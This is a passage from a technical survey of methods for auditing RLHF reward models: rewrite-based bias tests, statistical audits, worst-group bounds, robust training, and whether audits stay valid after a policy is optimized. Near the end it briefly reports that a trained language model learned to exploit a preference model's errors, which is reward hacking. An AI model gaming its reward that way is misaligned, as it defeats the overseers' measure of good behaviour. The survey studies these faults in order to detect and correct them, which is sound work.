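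Their solution is to have GPT-4o rewrite each text twice, first removing the attribute and then restoring it, and to compare the two rewrites. In the example, both rewrites scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, which is correct. As they added more typos across the whole dataset, the estimates from single rewrites grew more negative, while those from double rewrites stayed near zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

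Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two assumptions. The unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the reward must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The first assumption could fail for lists, for example, if the language model cuts words when it creates a list but adds connecting sentences when it removes one.

The correction can change conclusions about real reward models. For several leading models, the double rewrite gave a much smaller estimate of the effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short responses did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons.

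To save money, Wang and colleagues used single rewrites, comparing each edited response with the original. They told the rewriters not to fix mistakes, and GPT-5-mini, one of the three rewriters, rated most of the edits as nearly perfect. But the edits show signs of side effects. When two rewriters added the same attribute to the same response, the resulting reward changes had a correlation of only about 0.5. GPT-5-mini also produced the largest change in reward for 12 of the 17 candidates, compared with about six expected by chance. It was the only rewriter used in the search, so the search may have partly selected for quirks of its edits, although GPT-5-mini may simply add attributes more strongly. For "uses long, multi-sentence bullets", the effect was +6.37 with GPT-5-mini but only +0.27 and +0.99 with the others. Wang and colleagues required two rewriters to agree, which correctly removed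 this candidate.

General tidying can't explain the triple-space result, because it would raise the reward on every topic and wouldn't turn negative on seven of them.

### Descriptions that are too narrow

In one case, the search found a real bias but described only a special case of it. The reward model favoured an uncited quotation from an official in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues suspected a broader bias towards specific invented details that are false but not obviously wrong, and wrote a new attribute by hand to describe it. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as adding the quotation, but the judge chose the answers with these details only 16% of the time.

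Other descriptions may not identify why the reward rises. Several of the original responses in the paper's examples are bare refusals, such as "I can't help with that." Adding a sentence about mental health support or common mistakes more than doubles the length of such a response. The reward might rise with almost any relevant sentence added to a bare refusal. An auditor could check by adding a neutral sentence of the same length and seeing whether the reward rises as much.

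### Dependence on the judge

Wang and colleagues expect the choice of judge to matter little, because the biases in their examples are clearly undesirable. This is convincing for triple spaces and invented facts, but less convincing for the suggestion to talk to a mental health professional, which some people would welcome when a user is distressed about a conspiracy theory.

The search can also miss biases that the judge shares with the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM evaluators strongly favor sycophantic responses. If the judge and the reward model both favor them, J(A) is above 0.5 and the search discards the attribute, even if people dislike it.

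Questions with known answers avoid the problem because they don't rely on a judge's taste. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran hand-designed tests of this kind on five reward models, including Skywork-V2-8B. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was introduced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. These results fit the finding about invented details, which also involves a preference for confident falsehood. On school mathematics problems, an older model favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalized them enough to choose a shorter wrong answer more often. Fein and colleagues think training data designed to remove the old length bias may have created the opposite one.

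Removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation reduced its biases related to length, hedging and answer order. This did not work well for sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models.

### Reward Auditor

Some audits test a fixed list of changes and focus on statistics instead of search. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) takes pairs of responses where the better one is known and measures the reward model's confidence in that response before and after a change that shouldn't affect the verdict. Five changes affect the prompt: emphasis marks, spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The other five affect the responses: synonyms, extra length, headings and lists, translation, and translation combined with restructuring.

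For each pair i, let Δᵢ be the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. The effect size is the mean of Δ divided by its standard deviation. If the change has no effect, the two confidences are interchangeable, so flipping the sign of any Δᵢ should not change its distribution. The test randomly flips the signs B times, and c is the number of times the test statistic is at least as large as its original value. The p-value is (c + 1)/(B + 1). The audit runs ten such tests for each model, so Zang and colleagues also control the expected share of false alarms among the reported faults.

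They audited 26 reward models and LLM judges on RM-Bench, a benchmark covering chat, mathematics, code and safety. On chat, 22 of the 26 lost significant confidence under at least one change. The paper reports that 21 failed on both the prompt changes and the response changes, but its results table shows only 15 that did. Synonyms and translation caused the most trouble. For Skywork-V2-8B, the effect size for translation was 0.55, which would mean that confidence fell on about 71% of pairs if the changes in confidence followed a bell curve. The models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

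The test detects only losses of confidence, so it can miss a bias that raises confidence. Skywork-V2-8B became more confident after the responses were made longer (effect size −0.38) or given headings and lists (−0.49), and the audit counts neither as a fault. A loss of confidence is also not always an error. Suppose a reward model is 95% confident on a set of pairs where people agree with it 80% of the time. A change that lowers its confidence to 85% brings it closer to the actual rate of agreement, but the audit would count the change as damage.

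Zang and colleagues also trained language models against five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. Riskier reward models tended to give worse results when training included these changes, relative to training without them (rank correlation −0.88). With only ten reward models, chosen from the two ends of the scale, this correlation probably overstates the relationship. The audit can show that a known change causes more trouble in one part of a benchmark than another, but it can't identify a new change or an unlisted group.

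### Training a model to explain single pairs

*RewardExplainer*, from September 2026, starts from individual pairs instead of topics. It trains a small language model, the explainer, to state why a reward model scored one response above another:

1. GPT-4o writes explanations for a set of pairs, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
2. The explainer proposes several features for each new pair. A rewriting model adds each feature to the lower-scored response and removes it from the higher-scored one.
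3. A feature passes if the first edit raises the reward and the second lowers it. The explainer then trains to prefer features that pass over those that fail.

The test used 300 unseen pairs for each of three reward models, with three features per pair. Between 38% and 48% of the trained explainers' features passed in both directions, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o and 19–23% for an earlier method with a preset list of attributes. Feedback from the reward model helps, but more than half of the trained explainers' features still fail.

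Some of the descriptions that pass may name the wrong cause. In one published example, the prompt is "Why can cattle fly?" and the lower-scored response gives a muddled answer about wings. To add the feature "directly answers the question before providing additional context", the edit puts "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rises from 0.30 to 3.03. The edited answer is both more direct and more clearly correct, so either change could explain the increase.

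From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, the method found six possible biases. They were padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, broadening the topic, assertive wording and precise statements of uncertainty. To correct such biases, the researchers added the features to responses that people had rejected and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. As a control, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. These are the scores on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to superficial cues:

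| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data accounted for more than half of each improvement, but the targeted data did better every time, so the biases seem to be at least partly real. The method doesn't show which kinds of prompt a bias affects.

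### When a causal effect and a group error disagree

Edited pairs measure the causal effect of an attribute, which is how much the reward changes when adding that attribute is the only change to a response. The earlier audits measure group error, which is how far the model's probabilities are from people's choices on naturally occurring pairs, and either measure can be large when the other is zero.

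The reward model's preference for lists on how-to prompts may not be an error. The average gain of 2.30 corresponds to a predicted probability of about 91% that people prefer the version with a list. If people also chose that version 91% of the time, the reward model would be calibrated on those pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues' finding of low disagreement between preference models and people on list formatting also suggests that the preference may not be an error. The models chose the version with more structure 89.5% of the time, but people mostly liked the structure too.

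The film reviews can illustrate the opposite case. Suppose that reviews beginning with a vowel contain typos and the others don't. When only the first review in a pair begins with a vowel, the reward model gives it a 10% chance of being preferred, but people prefer it 30% of the time. A group audit would correctly find this 20-point error, but changing the first letter has no effect on the reward, so the vowel isn't the cause. The model penalizes typos too heavily, and training it to ignore first letters wouldn't fix that.

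The definition used by Wang and colleagues can also miss errors in the strength of a preference, because it requires the reward model and the judge to prefer opposite versions of a response. On Python questions, ending with "Hope this helps!" raised the reward by about 0.9, which implies a 71% probability that the version with the phrase is preferred. The judge chose each version half the time, so the attribute failed the final test. If people would also split evenly, the reward model is overconfident by about 21 percentage points on those pairs.

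Edited pairs can reveal faults that an audit of natural data would miss. None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces or "Hope this helps!", so there were no natural examples on which to measure error.

An auditor can use a group audit to find where the predictions are wrong and edits to find out why. Human votes on the edited pairs would then show whether the effect is a mistake. With 100 pairs and three votes on each, as in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, checking all 17 candidates for Skywork-V2-8B would take 5,100 judgements. The pairs should come from the prompts where the effect is strong, because votes pooled over all topics could hide a bias like the one towards triple spaces.

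## Groups defined only by where the loss is highest

An auditor can also bound the loss on hidden groups without describing them. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) methods evaluate or train a model by its loss on the worst part of the data. The loss on the worst subset of at least a given size is an upper bound on the loss of every group that large or larger, including groups that nobody has listed and no embedding reveals. Multicalibration can't provide this bound because it guarantees nothing outside its group class. With noisy labels, however, the bound is often too high to be useful, and the inputs in the worst subset may have nothing in common except that their loss is high by chance.

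### The worst subset is the top of the loss ranking

Suppose the subset must contain at least a share α of the inputs. If it leaves out an input with a higher loss than one of its members, swapping the two raises its average loss. Enlarging it beyond α can only bring in inputs with losses no higher than those already there. The worst subset is therefore the α share of inputs with the highest losses, and the worst-case loss W(α) is their average. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, write it in a form that is easy to compute:

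W(α) = minimum over η of { η + E[max(loss − η, 0)] / α }

For any η, the average loss in a group that makes up at least a share α of inputs is at most η plus 1/α times the average of max(loss − η, 0) over all inputs. This holds because the group's average loss is at most η plus its own average of max(loss − η, 0). That quantity is never negative, so its average in the group is at most 1/α times its average over all inputs. This upper bound is lowest when η is the loss that separates the worst α share of inputs from the rest.

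If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst group's error rate depends only on the overall error rate and the minimum group size, α. The reward model in the running example disagrees with people on 19% of the pairs. When α is 19% or less, the adversary can choose a group made up entirely of disagreements, so the worst error rate is 100%. When α is larger, the worst error rate is 0.19/α, which is 76% for a quarter of the data and 38% for half. These figures would be the same whether every error concerned drug doses or the errors were scattered at random.

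*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a general version. The adversary can reweight the data in any way that stays within a fixed statistical distance of the original. With a 0-or-1 loss, it can raise the error rate only by shifting weight from correct cases to errors, so the worst-case error rate depends only on how many errors there are. The model with the lower average error therefore also has the lower worst-case error, unless both models' worst-case errors have reached 100%. A developer who compares reward models by worst-case error rate will choose the same one as a developer who compares them by overall accuracy.

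### A perfect model with a terrible worst quarter

A continuous loss, such as the logarithmic loss used to train reward models, does distinguish between errors, but noise in human labels can dominate it. Suppose 75% of people prefer one of the responses in every pair, and the reward model predicts exactly 0.75 for that response. Each pair has one label from a randomly chosen person. The loss is 0.29 when the label agrees with the majority and 1.39 when it doesn't, and it averages 0.56.

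The quarter of pairs with the highest loss are those whose labels went against the majority. The model's error rate on them is 100%, and its loss is about two and a half times the average. But these pairs have no prompt or response property in common, because they got dissenting annotators by chance. If new annotators labelled the same pairs, 75% of the new labels would agree with the model, so there is no flaw in the model to fix here.

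Training against this worst quarter would make the model worse. A model that predicts 0.5 everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on every pair, so its loss on the worst quarter is also 0.69, much lower than 1.39. With a minimum size of 25%, a model that has learned nothing therefore has a lower DRO loss than one that is exactly right. The same is true for any minimum size up to half of the data. Hu and colleagues show more generally that a solution found by this kind of training also solves ordinary training with a steeper loss, one that penalizes large losses more heavily. They warn that a steeper loss makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers.

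Discarding the pairs with the highest loss as outliers first doesn't help with preference data. In this example, it would remove the dissenting votes, and a model trained on the remaining pairs would learn to predict 100% instead of 75%.

Selecting the pairs with the highest loss can also miss a real slice. Suppose the model in the running example is 75% confident on the 300 pairs in the slice and 82% confident on the others. A disagreement then has a loss of 1.39 inside the slice and 1.71 outside it. There are 1,746 disagreements outside the slice, so the 3% of pairs with the highest loss all come from outside it.

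### What the ceiling was designed for

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known use of DRO for hidden groups. It addresses services such as speech recognition, where people with a minority accent get worse results, stop using the product and so disappear from the data for the next version. In one of the paper's simulations, a classifier starts out about equally accurate on two groups of equal size, but after 500 rounds of retraining, one group has almost vanished.

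They prove that if a group makes up a share α of the data, its loss is at most the worst-case loss over all reweightings within a chi-squared divergence of (1/α − 1)² from the data. A developer therefore needs to know only the size of the smallest group. This set of reweightings is larger than the set of subsets of size α, which raises the bound. For a model with a 19% error rate, the bound on a group's error rate reaches 100% for every group smaller than about a third of the data.

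Hashimoto and colleagues note that the ceiling is tighter when the loss varies much more between groups than within them. In one of their examples, each user has a value of −1 or 1, and the model predicts one number for everybody, with a squared loss. If 60% of users have the value 1, ordinary training leads the model to predict 0.2, which gives the majority a loss of 0.64 and the minority 1.44. DRO with a minimum group size of 40% leads it to predict 0, which gives everybody a loss of 1. DRO finds the minority without labels because all members of a group have the same loss. Preference data is close to the opposite case, since a single disputed label can move the loss on a pair from 0.29 to 1.39.

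They also tested the approach with crowdworkers using a text autocomplete system, and report higher satisfaction among minority users.

### Averaging out the noise first

Li and colleagues reduce the effect of noise by choosing covariates Z, such as the topic of a prompt or the length of a response. They average the loss over all inputs with the same Z before the adversary chooses the group with the highest loss. In the 75% example, any Z that leaves out the label gives every pair an average loss of 0.56, so the worst quarter has the same average loss as the rest.

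The table applies this to the running example. In the last column, Z records whether a pair belongs to the slice, which is the ideal choice:

| Minimum size of the group | Worst error rate without averaging | Worst error rate given Z |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 60% |
| 10% | 100% | 31% |
| 20% | 96% | 24% |
| 50% | 39% | 21% |
| 100% | 19% | 19% |

A developer may not know which minimum group size to choose. Li and colleagues therefore also find the smallest size at which the worst-case loss is still acceptable, which they call a certificate of robustness. If an error rate of 25% is acceptable, the certificate here is 18% given Z, meaning that every group defined by Z with at least 18% of the pairs has an error rate of at most 25%. Without the averaging, the certificate is 77%.

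In practice nobody observes the average loss for each Z, so a regression has to estimate it. Their estimator then corrects the regression's predictions with the actual losses, which comes to nearly the same thing as this procedure:

1. On one part of the data, fit a regression that predicts the loss from Z.
2. On the rest, select the α share of inputs with the highest predicted loss.
3. Average the actual losses of those inputs. Repeat with the parts exchanged and average the results.

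This method is similar to the audit that trains a second model to predict the errors, and it can fail in the same way. If the regression can't identify the slice, it selects the wrong inputs, the average loss comes out too low, and the certificate makes the model look better than it is. The paper's error bound accounts for this with a term equal to the regression's unavoidable error multiplied by 2/α, which is about 67 for a 3% group.

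The choice of Z matters just as much. If Z includes the whole input and its label, averaging has no effect and the method reduces to the plain worst case. If Z contains only the topic, the certificate doesn't cover dialects unless dialect and topic are correlated. Z and the regression determine which groups are covered, as the group class does in multicalibration.

Averaging the loss also doesn't separate error from disagreement, so the adversary will still choose pairs on which people are evenly split. An auditor of a reward model could avoid this by ranking by the excess loss described earlier.

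Li and colleagues tested the method on medical data and satellite images. In the medical test, four models predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients, with all patient features as Z. On the worst 5% of patients, the loss was up to six times the average. Linear regression did about as well as the more complex models even on these patients, which supports using the simple model.

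The satellite test is better evidence that the estimate is useful. Four neural networks classified land use in images taken up to 2013, all with an accuracy of about 60%. A network called DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss, but one built on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, had the lowest worst-case loss over groups defined by metadata such as region and year. The CLIP model was also the most accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, at 56% against 51–53% for the others. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it scored 38% against 31–33%. Choosing by worst-case loss would therefore have selected the most accurate model for the later images without using any of them. However, this is one comparison of four models, and earlier work had already found CLIP to be unusually robust.

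### Limiting the adversary to simple groups

Adversarially Reweighted Learning (ARL), introduced by Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020), trains two models in turn. The learner makes predictions, and the adversary weights each training example to raise the learner's weighted loss. ARL deals with noise by requiring the adversary to compute these weights from the example's features and label, so it can raise the weight of a region but can't freely single out individual errors. The adversary that worked best in the experiments was a linear function.

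The idea comes directly from multicalibration. Lahoti and colleagues cite the notion of computationally identifiable groups from Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. A more expressive adversary corresponds to a larger class of groups, so it can find finer groups but is also more likely to fit noise.

They compared ARL with ordinary training and with the DRO method of Hashimoto and colleagues on three tabular datasets. They removed race and sex from the data and used them only to measure results. The scores are AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, for the group on which each model did worst:

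| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO, tuned for overall AUC | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school admission) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL beat DRO on all three datasets. Compared with ordinary training, it improved results by only about one point on Adult and LSAC, and did slightly worse on COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that COMPAS was harder because its labels are noisy and its features predict group membership less well. A linear model predicted race with 61% accuracy on COMPAS, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC.

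Part of the gain on Adult may come from correcting an imbalance between the labels rather than from finding hidden groups. Only 23% of the people in that dataset have the positive label, and the adversary gave high weights to all of them, including those the learner already classified correctly.

In another experiment, they randomly flipped some of the training labels in Adult. With the minimum group size for DRO set to 20%, DRO and ARL performed about equally until 20% of the labels were wrong. Beyond that, DRO got much worse. This fits the calculation above, since at that point mislabelled examples can fill the whole worst group. Wrong labels also reduced ARL's performance, but by less.

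For preference pairs, the adversary would have to work without seeing the label. If the response the reward model scores higher always comes first, the label shows whether the model was wrong, and even a linear adversary could raise the weight of every pair where the model and the label disagree. Hiding the label prevents this, but the adversary would still give more weight to topics that divide people.

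### Whether robust training helps in practice

In the largest comparison among these sources, no method consistently beat ordinary training on overall, per-group or worst-group performance. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested separate models for each group, balanced sampling, choosing the model with the best worst-group performance, and five versions of DRO. The models predicted deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions from three databases of patient records, the largest with 212,140 patients.

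There were a few exceptions, such as balanced sampling improving calibration for Black patients in one task. In that same task, DRO with age groups made predictions worse, particularly for younger patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that improving results for a group may require more data or less noisy data.

All the methods in that study used known groups, defined by age, sex and race. The study therefore doesn't directly test training without group labels, which is harder because the method must also find the groups. Having labels for some groups may not help the others either. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) proves that when a list of groups is incomplete, robust training on the listed groups either brings no improvement for some omitted group or allows a solution that is worse for it.

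Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, applied DRO to reward models without group labels. Their adversary can move a share ρ of the weight within each small batch of training pairs. In the worst case, it takes that weight from the pairs with the lowest losses and puts all of it on the single pair with the highest loss. In a batch of 64 with ρ = 0.2, that pair would count about 14 times as much as usual, and it may well reflect a labelling mistake or a minority opinion.

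They trained a two-billion-parameter model on 400,000 pairs and tested it on RewardBench, with five runs for each setting:

| ρ | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.5 | 45.0 | 81.0 | 66.8 | 72.3 |
| 0.1 | 96.6 | 44.3 | 80.8 | 68.9 | 72.7 |
| 0.2 | 97.1 | 42.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 | 72.9 |
| 0.4 | 87.2 | 33.5 | 71.2 | 52.1 | 61.0 |
| 1.0 | 60.6 | 32.3 | 48.2 | 44.7 | 46.4 |

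The best average is only 0.6 points above ordinary training, about one standard error. The paper emphasizes a 4.6-point gain on reasoning, but that is less than two standard errors. The clearest effect is a 2.5-point loss on hard chat comparisons, which is more than three standard errors. The model was already weakest in that category, and the method is designed to protect the worst case. At ρ = 1, all the weight in each batch goes to one pair, and the model does worse than guessing.

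Mandal and colleagues got better results when they applied the same idea to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. At the best setting, accuracy on MT-Bench rose from 61.1% to 64.4%. These tests measure how well a model handles new datasets, but they don't identify hidden groups on which the original model failed.

In principle, their adversary could choose prompts instead of labelled pairs. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes this version for preference training, in which the adversary picks the prompts with the highest average loss. This is the same fix as averaging over Z, with the prompt as Z. But most preference datasets have few votes per prompt, so a model would have to estimate the averages.

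Preference training works better when it has information about the groups. In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) keep a weight for each labelled group of annotators, raise it as that group's losses accumulate, and report significant improvements for the worst-off groups. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) shows that such methods depend on correct groups. In a test on film ratings, clusters raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.7% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst clusters from 12.5 to 11.3 points. With random cluster labels, the gain in accuracy disappeared.

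When annotators' groups are unknown, a developer could try to infer them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that alternate between guessing each annotator's type and fitting a model for each type. Anonymous votes can't reveal those types, but a modest change in data collection, pairing votes by the same person, would help. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that such pairs are enough to estimate how much people's preferences vary.

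### Searching for single failures

As the minimum size shrinks towards zero, the worst group becomes a single input. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for such inputs, and they generate new responses instead of looking through a dataset. Their method, REFORM, works as follows:

1. Take a language model trained to write responses that people prefer. At each step, consider its five likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words).
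2. Choose among them by how low the reward model scores the response so far, with a term for how likely each token is. The result should be a good response with a low score.
3. Do the reverse with a language model trained on flipped preferences, to get bad responses with high scores.
4. Keep a good response if it scores below the original rejected one, and a bad response if it scores above the original chosen one.
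5. Add these cases to the training data with the correct labels and train the reward model again from scratch.

The search doesn't need a list of suspected biases. It was much better than random changes or prompts based on listed attributes at finding good responses with low scores. Those simpler methods already worked well for finding bad responses with high scores.

Retraining used about 10% more pairs. Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the reward models on responses with added padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. They report that robustness improved by 35–45% on average, although the models became slightly more vulnerable to capital letters. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which is a difference of three and nine pairs in test sets of 512. The models had to be retrained from scratch. When the researchers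 trained the existing reward model further on the failures alone, its accuracy on the second dataset fell to 51.5%, hardly better than guessing.

These failures don't form a subpopulation. Like a cluster made only of errors, they can't be used to estimate how often the model fails on similar responses. The search also builds them token by token to mislead the model, so they may almost never occur in ordinary use. And the method doesn't identify what the failures have in common. In one published example, the "good" response that gets a low score is a refusal to help with a crime, full of misspellings and stray capitals. The low score might be due to the refusal, the misspellings or the capitals, and each would define a different group. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that their method finds failures but not the reasons for them.

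Some cases may also not be failures. Two language models, not people, judged whether the generated responses were still good or bad, mainly by how harmful they were. A reader might reasonably prefer a well-written answer to a garbled one.

An auditor can still draw hypotheses from the list, such as that the reward model has a problem with misspellings, and test each one on ordinary pairs, just as they would test the description of a slice.

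### When a ceiling is enough

Worst-case methods are most useful when someone needs to know how bad a failure could be but not what causes it. For example, a company might want to know whether a reward model is safe to use on mathematics problems, where the right answer is known and labels contain little noise. Suppose the model chooses the wrong answer on 1% of 10,000 pairs. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is very likely below 1.2%. A group that makes up a fraction α of such problems then has an error rate of at most 0.012/α, which is 12% for a tenth of the problems and 6% for a fifth.

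This ceiling holds for all groups at once, whether they are defined by language, writing style or a user trait. The company doesn't need a search algorithm, an embedding or a correction for multiple tests, because the calculation uses only one average.

The ceiling is still weak for small groups, at 40% for a group with 3% of the problems. It also assumes that the mixture of problems will be the same in use as in the test. For ordinary preference data, where 19% of labels disagree with the model, the ceiling is 95% for a group with a fifth of the pairs, which rules out almost nothing. A high ceiling could come from a serious fault in one group or from ordinary disagreement spread across all groups, and telling these apart requires covariates or a group class.

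## Whether an audit still holds after a model is trained against the reward model

An audit measures a reward model's error on a sample of responses. Training then makes the language model favour responses that the reward model scores highly. Some of those responses are good and others are overrated, so a fault that was too rare to matter in the audit sample can become common in the trained model's responses. The prompts usually stay the same during training, so a group such as "questions about drug doses" keeps its share, but the mix of responses within the group changes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists this growth of error among the most important open problems in the statistics of RLHF.

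### How selection multiplies a rare error

Best-of-n sampling is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose that a share s of the responses to a prompt have some flaw, and that the reward model always gives them the top scores. The winner then has the flaw unless all n samples lack it, which gives a probability of

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

An auditor would see a flaw with s = 0.5% in one response out of 200. If the reward model scores flawed responses above all others, best-of-n selects a flawed response 7.7% of the time for n = 16, 27% for n = 64 and 72% for n = 256.

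Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of response at most n times as common, because if a share s of ordinary responses has a flaw, the chance that at least one of n samples has it is at most n·s. The actual factor depends on the response's rank. A response that outscores a share u of the ordinary responses to its prompt becomes n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as common. With n = 64, that factor is 34 at the 99th percentile but only 0.08 at the 90th. Responses below about the 94th percentile become rarer, so errors among them matter less after selection.

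Suppose an audit shows that every group's share times its average residual is at most τ. If one response in each pair comes from best-of-n and the other is an ordinary sample, the limit rises to nτ, even when the audit covers the right groups. If both come from best-of-n, it rises to n²τ. To keep the error below 0.05 in the first case with n = 64, the audit needs a tolerance of about 0.0008. Under the 1/ε³ rule for a finite class, the number of labels needed grows from 8,000 at a tolerance of 0.05 to about two billion.

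Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit. In theory, the best policy under a drift penalty of strength β multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, so overrating a response by δ multiplies its odds against a correctly scored one by exp(δ/β). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this to trace how a systematic shift in annotators' choices passes through the reward model into the language model. For example, if annotators choose one of two equally good responses 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a reward lead of 0.2. That lead multiplies its odds by about 7 when β = 0.1 and by about 23,000 when β = 0.02. β alone therefore gives little protection against such errors, although real training usually stops well short of this optimum.

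### When a guarantee carries over to new data

A theorem by Kim, Kern and colleagues, in *Universal adaptability* (2022), gives a condition under which an audit remains valid on data it never sampled. Let w be the density ratio, meaning how many times as common a case is in the new data as in the old. Then

E_new[y − p] = E_old[w · (y − p)]

The right-hand side is the quantity that multiaccuracy keeps near zero, with w as a weight in place of yes-or-no group membership. If the group class contains w, the audit of the old data limits the average error on the new data. If it doesn't, the limit grows by at most the average of |w − c| over the old data, where c is the function in the class closest to w. One audit therefore covers every new population whose ratio is in the class or close to it. The theorem assumes the relationship between a case and its label is the same in the old and new data.

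Kim and colleagues tested this on two American health surveys with different mixtures of people. The 15-year death rate was 27.7% in the first and 17.6% in the second. A random forest trained on the first survey estimated the second survey's rate with an error of 1.1 percentage points, and multicalibrating the forest on the first survey reduced the error to 0.5. They created much larger shifts in a second test, on voting. After an audit with decision trees, the corrected predictor did well on shifts that followed a decision tree but had considerable errors on shifts that followed a logistic regression. The guarantee depends on choosing a class of audit models that matches the shift.

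The theorem concerns the average error over the whole new population. To keep a guarantee for one group, the class must also contain w multiplied by that group's membership function. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) generalizes this condition, requiring that multiplying any function in the class by a density ratio give another function in the class for multicalibration to still hold. *Multicalibration Boosting* extends the guarantee to ratios near the class, with an error that grows with the size of the shift.

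### Whether a trained language model meets the condition

The assumption about labels is plausible here, because people's preference between two given texts shouldn't depend on which model wrote them. In theory, the ratio depends only on a response's score and its prompt, through n·uⁿ⁻¹ for best-of-n and exp(r/β) for reinforcement learning. For a pair, it is the product of the two responses' ratios.

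Most of the audits described so far would still miss failures among top-scoring responses, because they sort pairs by predicted probability, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. Two top-scoring responses can have the same score difference as two mediocre ones, but training makes top-scoring pairs common and mediocre ones rare. An auditor can fix this by adding a feature for each response's rank among samples for the same prompt, so that the audit can identify groups such as "both responses are in the top 2% for their prompt".

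The harder problem is that the audit has too little data on such pairs. For pairs of responses that each won a best-of-64 selection, the average squared weight is about 1,040. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 10,000 ordinary pairs provide about as much information as 10 selected ones. So even if the class contains the right ratio, the audit can't measure the error on the selected pairs.

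Reinforcement learning can produce much larger ratios. If training makes every token of a 200-token response 5% more likely, the whole response becomes 17,000 times as likely. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, faced this problem when they tried to keep a reward model accurate during training without collecting new labels. They paused training, refitted the reward model on the original pairs, weighting each pair by its density ratio, and resumed. Their bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight.

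In a toy task with two-dimensional actions instead of text, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own samples fell quickly as the policy changed, and refitting it with the full weights restored its accuracy. With language models, the weights varied too much, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This removes almost all of the correction, since a weight of 17,000 becomes 1.01.

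The method still improved results on a summarization task. A one-billion-parameter model trained with it beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO. The larger reward model that had labelled the data also judged these comparisons. But the method also moves the starting point for the drift penalty at each stage. In a separate set of single runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full three-stage method reached 71.7%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from moving the starting point, not from a more accurate reward model.

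### Early evidence from preference models

Researchers noticed the gap between calibration and robustness early on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic studied preference models (another name for reward models) with up to 52 billion parameters. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out data, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident.

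The preference model's accuracy fell when both responses in a pair had high scores. This alone doesn't show miscalibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated model should then predict close to 50%. In a second experiment, which gives better evidence, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained language models against only the first. The two preference models gave similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first gave higher scores, which suggests that the language model had learned to exploit that preference model's particular errors. Larger preference models were more robust. The experiment probably understates the problem, because two models trained on similar data can share faults that the comparison can't detect.

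The shift also differed between kinds of prompt. After training, the language model's scores on prompts designed to provoke harmful behaviour were at the upper end of the range in the preference model's data, while its scores on ordinary requests for help were still well within the usual range. An audit can therefore become outdated for one group of prompts but remain valid for another, and an average over all prompts would hide the difference.

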